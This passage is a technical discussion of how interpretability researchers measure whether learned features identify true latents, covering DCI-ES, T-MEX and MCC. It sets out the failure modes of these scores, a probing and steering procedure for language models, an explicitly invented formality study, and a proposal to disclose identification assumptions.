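Mueller and colleagues took their disentanglement (D), completeness (C), informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) scores from *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022). D and C measure mixing, based on how much each recovered latent contributes to predicting each true one. Both use entropy, which penalises even slight mixing. With two true latents, a recovered latent whose contributions split 90% to 10% between them has a D of only 0.53.

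I is 1 when the best probe predicts perfectly. For E, Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity and plot their error against capacity. E is 1 when the simplest probe already does as well as the best one. If the simplest probe is linear, the scores have this reading:

- I = E = 1 indicates linear identification.
- D = C = I = 1 indicates elementwise identification.
- All four at 1 indicate identification up to order and sign, after standardising every variable. In the original units, this is identification up to scale.

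The cubed latents in the table score 1 on D, C and I but below 1 on E. The sum and difference score 1 on I and E but 0 on D and C.

The elementwise reading requires equal numbers of true and recovered latents and a smooth, invertible probe. A recovered latent's importance must also be zero exactly when the probe ignores it. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not meet these conditions. The importance measure they use with neural networks may violate the last condition, and random forests satisfy it but are not invertible.

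Explicitness (E) also depends on the type of probe. For a linear mixture of the true latents behind images of a robot arm, E was 1.0 with neural network probes but 0.72 with random forests, which can only approximate a sloping line with steps. A high E is also not enough without high informativeness (I). Noisy copies of the true latents had an E of 0.99 but an I of 0.89.

Yao and colleagues' T-MEX score checks only which true latents each recovered latent depends on. For every pair of a true and a recovered latent, it tests whether the two are independent given all the other true latents. The score is the number of test results that differ from the pattern the theory predicts, so lower is better. A correct representation can still score above zero because of false positives. If two dependences should be absent and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the expected score is 0.10 even when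 every real dependence is detected.

In one simulation, a coordinate was supposed to depend on only one of three causally related latents. The average T-MEX was 0.12 for a well-trained encoder and rose to 2.00 after the researchers mixed in the other two latents. R² was much less helpful, since it was still 0.94 for the intended latent after the mixing. Before the mixing, it was already 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two latents, because the latents influence one another.

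T-MEX does not test scale, since z and z³ both depend on z alone. The square z² also depends on z alone, but it gives z and −z the same value, so even a perfect T-MEX score does not establish elementwise identification.

### How the scores fail

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on encoders they built by formula rather than trained, so any wrong result had to come from the score. Most experiments used 1,000 samples of five latents and averaged over five random seeds.

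Correlated latents produce false positives. Let ẑ_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2 and ẑ_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2, where both latents have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The correlation within each matched pair is

(1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ),

which rises from 0.89 at ρ = 0 to 0.99 at ρ = 0.9, although the encoder mixes the latents in the same way throughout. In the simulations, the MCC of a mixing encoder reached 0.97. Linear R² stayed at 1, which is correct for affine identification. D had the opposite problem, since even moderate mixing brought it close to zero, where it is hard to distinguish from a failure to recover anything.

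MCC can also be perfect when an encoder loses most of the latents, because it averages only over matched pairs. When an encoder kept one of ten independent latents, MCC was 1.0, while R² fell to about 0.1. Joshi and colleagues prove that D and C also approach 1 in this situation, yet D declined in their simulations, possibly because of a difference in normalisation. The proof lets the importances for a lost latent shrink to zero, whereas Eastwood and colleagues define them to add up to 1, so a lost latent keeps its full weight. If voltage equals current times resistance, an encoder can drop voltage without losing information, but no score distinguished this from a real loss.

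Having more recovered latents than true ones causes further errors. MCC matches each latent with a single coordinate, so it is too low if an encoder spreads each latent over several, as when it stores an angle as a sine and a cosine. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to 0.65 with ten, although the latents remained fully recoverable. For linear mixtures, D rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of latents.

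With few samples, even random numbers can score well, because MCC picks the best of many chance correlations. Pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many recovered latents as samples. Joshi and colleagues therefore distrust MCC whenever the number of recovered latents m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n. But this ratio seems to be a poor guide at larger scales. By their own formula, pure noise scores roughly at least √(2 log m / n), which is 0.48 for 10 features with 20 samples but 0.05 for 4,096 features with 8,192 samples, though the ratio is 0.5 in both cases. They also recommend computing the score for a random encoder with the same m and n and reporting it alongside the real one, which doesn't rely on a fixed ratio.

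These problems affect much of the literature. Of 62 papers on related topics from 2020 to 2025, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI scores. Good scores may also be weak evidence of control, since Mueller and colleagues found that they did not predict selective steering.

### A procedure for language models

Nobody knows the true latents behind a language model's activations, but human labels can stand in for some of them. The following steps give evidence about both mixing and scale:

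1. Collect labels with at least three ordered levels, such as formality ratings from 1 to 5.
2. Fit linear, additive monotone and flexible probes to the labels, and compare them on held-out data.
3. Repeat the analysis with independently trained encoders and, if possible, independently trained networks.
4. Steer by several fixed amounts from several starting points, and measure the change in the output.

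**Labels.** An experiment with only two label levels cannot detect a curved relation between labels and recovered values. More levels help, but whether the relation looks curved depends on the numbers assigned to them. Suppose emails rated 1, 2 and 3 have average recovered values of 0, 1 and 3. The relation is curved, but it becomes a straight line if we relabel the levels 1, 2 and 4. The analysis is worth repeating with a few such relabellings to see which conclusions depend on the spacing.

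*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) finds that a model with 1.5 billion parameters arranges sizes, digits and months along roughly straight lines that follow their rank. Neighbouring ranks are equally spaced by definition, so this result does not establish how far apart the sizes themselves are. One should check individual inputs as well as averages because, as Bassi and Tomar point out, the average activations for each level can lie near a line even when the individual activations do not.

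An ordinal regression probe is a useful addition because it does not assume that levels are evenly spaced. It fits a weighted sum of the activations and the cutoffs between levels together. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) compares linear, ordinal and neural network probes that predict the language level of learners' essays. As the title indicates, the probes did not generalize to other collections of essays, so the held-out data should include texts from a different source.

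Comparing two probes is informative only if at least one of them predicts well. *PoolBench* (2026) counts a concept as linear when a linear probe's AUROC is within 0.02 of a neural network's. For some concepts that failed this test, both probes were close to chance, so the failure was not evidence of a nonlinear representation. Squared error is also a better measure for graded labels, because AUROC measures only the order of a probe's scores and not the spacing between them.

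Plotting a coordinate from one training run against its best match in another shows how far the two runs agree. A straight line means they agree on scale, and a monotone curve means they agree only on order. A diffuse cloud suggests noise or mixing, and regressing one run's coordinate on all the coordinates from the other can help tell which.

The effect of a steering intervention should be measured with readers' ratings of the generated text rather than with the probe that supplied the steering direction, because adding a given vector to the activations changes a linear probe's score by the same amount whatever the input. Readers' ratings of other concepts in the text will reveal side effects.

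| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe does as well as the others | The labels are linearly readable over the tested range | Whether the latent has the same spacing as the labels, and whether the network uses it |
| The additive monotone probe clearly beats the linear one | At least one coordinate is probably curved relative to the labels | Whether the coordinate or the labels are unevenly spaced |
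| Only the flexible probe does well | The labels are predictable from the representation | Whether the cause is an interaction, a non-monotone curve or a probe that learned the task itself |
| No probe does well | Nothing about scale | Whether the information is missing, the labels are poor or the data are too few |
| Runs agree on order but not on spacing | Claims about order | Which spacing, if any, matches the latent |
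| Runs agree on spacing | Training settles on a consistent scale | Whether it is the latent's own scale |
| Steering has equal effects from every start, and they double with the strength | A constant dose on the outcome's scale, within the tested range | Larger doses and effects on concepts nobody measured |
| Steering has unequal effects | The dose depends on the starting point | Whether the curve comes from the coordinate, the later layers or the outcome's scale |

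### An invented study

The study in this subsection and its numbers are invented. A team collects 2,000 emails, and readers rate each email's formality from 1 to 5. The team trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations and selects eight features related to formality. On held-out emails, a linear probe on these features has an R² of 0.70, an additive monotone probe 0.80 and a flexible probe 0.81.

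The feature that tracks formality best averages 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 2.3 and 4.7 on emails rated 1 to 5, respectively. The best cutoff on this feature separates emails rated 4 or 5 from the rest with 88% accuracy on held-out emails. Across five training runs, the matching features have an average Spearman correlation of 0.97 and a Pearson correlation of 0.88. A cutoff at half the feature's maximum selects between 9% and 31% of the emails, depending on the run.

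The team then raises the feature while the model rewrites emails, and new readers rate the results.

| Rating before steering | Change after adding 1 | Change after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| 3 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

Adding 1 also lowers friendliness ratings by 0.6 on average. Finally, the team compares complaints with invitations and finds that the feature rises by about 0.3 from rating 1 to rating 2 in both.

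The feature is curved relative to the ratings, because each step is twice as large as the one before. But if the team relabelled the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the averages would lie on a straight line. The team therefore cannot tell from the data whether the feature stretches formality or the readers compress it. Ratings cannot exceed 5, which may also explain part of the smaller effect on emails that were already formal.

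The team can follow the wording in Joshi and colleagues' *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The paper uses "decodable" for what a probe shows and treats "represents" and "encodes" as stronger claims than either a probe or an intervention supports.

| Practice | Draft claim | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents formality linearly. | Readers' formality ratings are decodable from eight features, and monotone curves predict them better than a linear probe does. |
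| Dose | Doubling the steering strength doubles the gain in formality. | Raising the feature made emails more formal from all three starting ratings. Adding 1 had about four times as much effect from a rating of 1 as from a rating of 4, and it made emails less friendly. |
| Arithmetic | Adding the step from rating 1 to rating 2 makes any email one level more formal. | The step from rating 1 to rating 2 is about the same in complaints and invitations. The step from 3 to 4 is four times as large. |
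| Threshold | An email is formal when the feature exceeds half its maximum. | A cutoff fitted to readers' ratings separates emails rated 4 or 5 from the rest with 88% accuracy. |

To make the result of steering predictable, the team could clamp the feature to 1.1, its average value for emails rated 3, and check whether emails from every starting point then receive a rating near 3.

### Disclosing identification assumptions

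Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that papers state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they estimate causal effects. A paper would have to:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
- name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
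- for each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a statement of what would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

They argue that good results on a validation metric do not establish identification. Steering with an autoencoder feature can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not that the autoencoder found the only valid set of features. They cite Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

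Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six papers discussed the assumptions in part and four not at all. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so partially. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers resolved coding disagreements.

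These counts are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders in the larger audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as venue, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. Their agreement beyond chance was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted validation. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and say their case rests on the logic of causal claims, not on the counts.

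The proposal extends easily to scale, though it does not specifically address it. The invented study could list the assumption that its main feature increases with formality. The high rank correlation between runs and the rising averages support this assumption. A type of email in which more formal examples had lower values of the feature would count against it. If the assumption failed, the team would have to withdraw the threshold claim for such emails, but the ratings could still be decodable from all eight features together.

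Lin and Liu reply to three objections. They tell critics who see interpretability as engineering that the rules apply only to papers that use causal language. They answer those who find formal disclosure premature by saying that authors need only state the assumptions their interventions already rely on, in whatever framework they prefer. They accept that the sections could turn into boilerplate and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.
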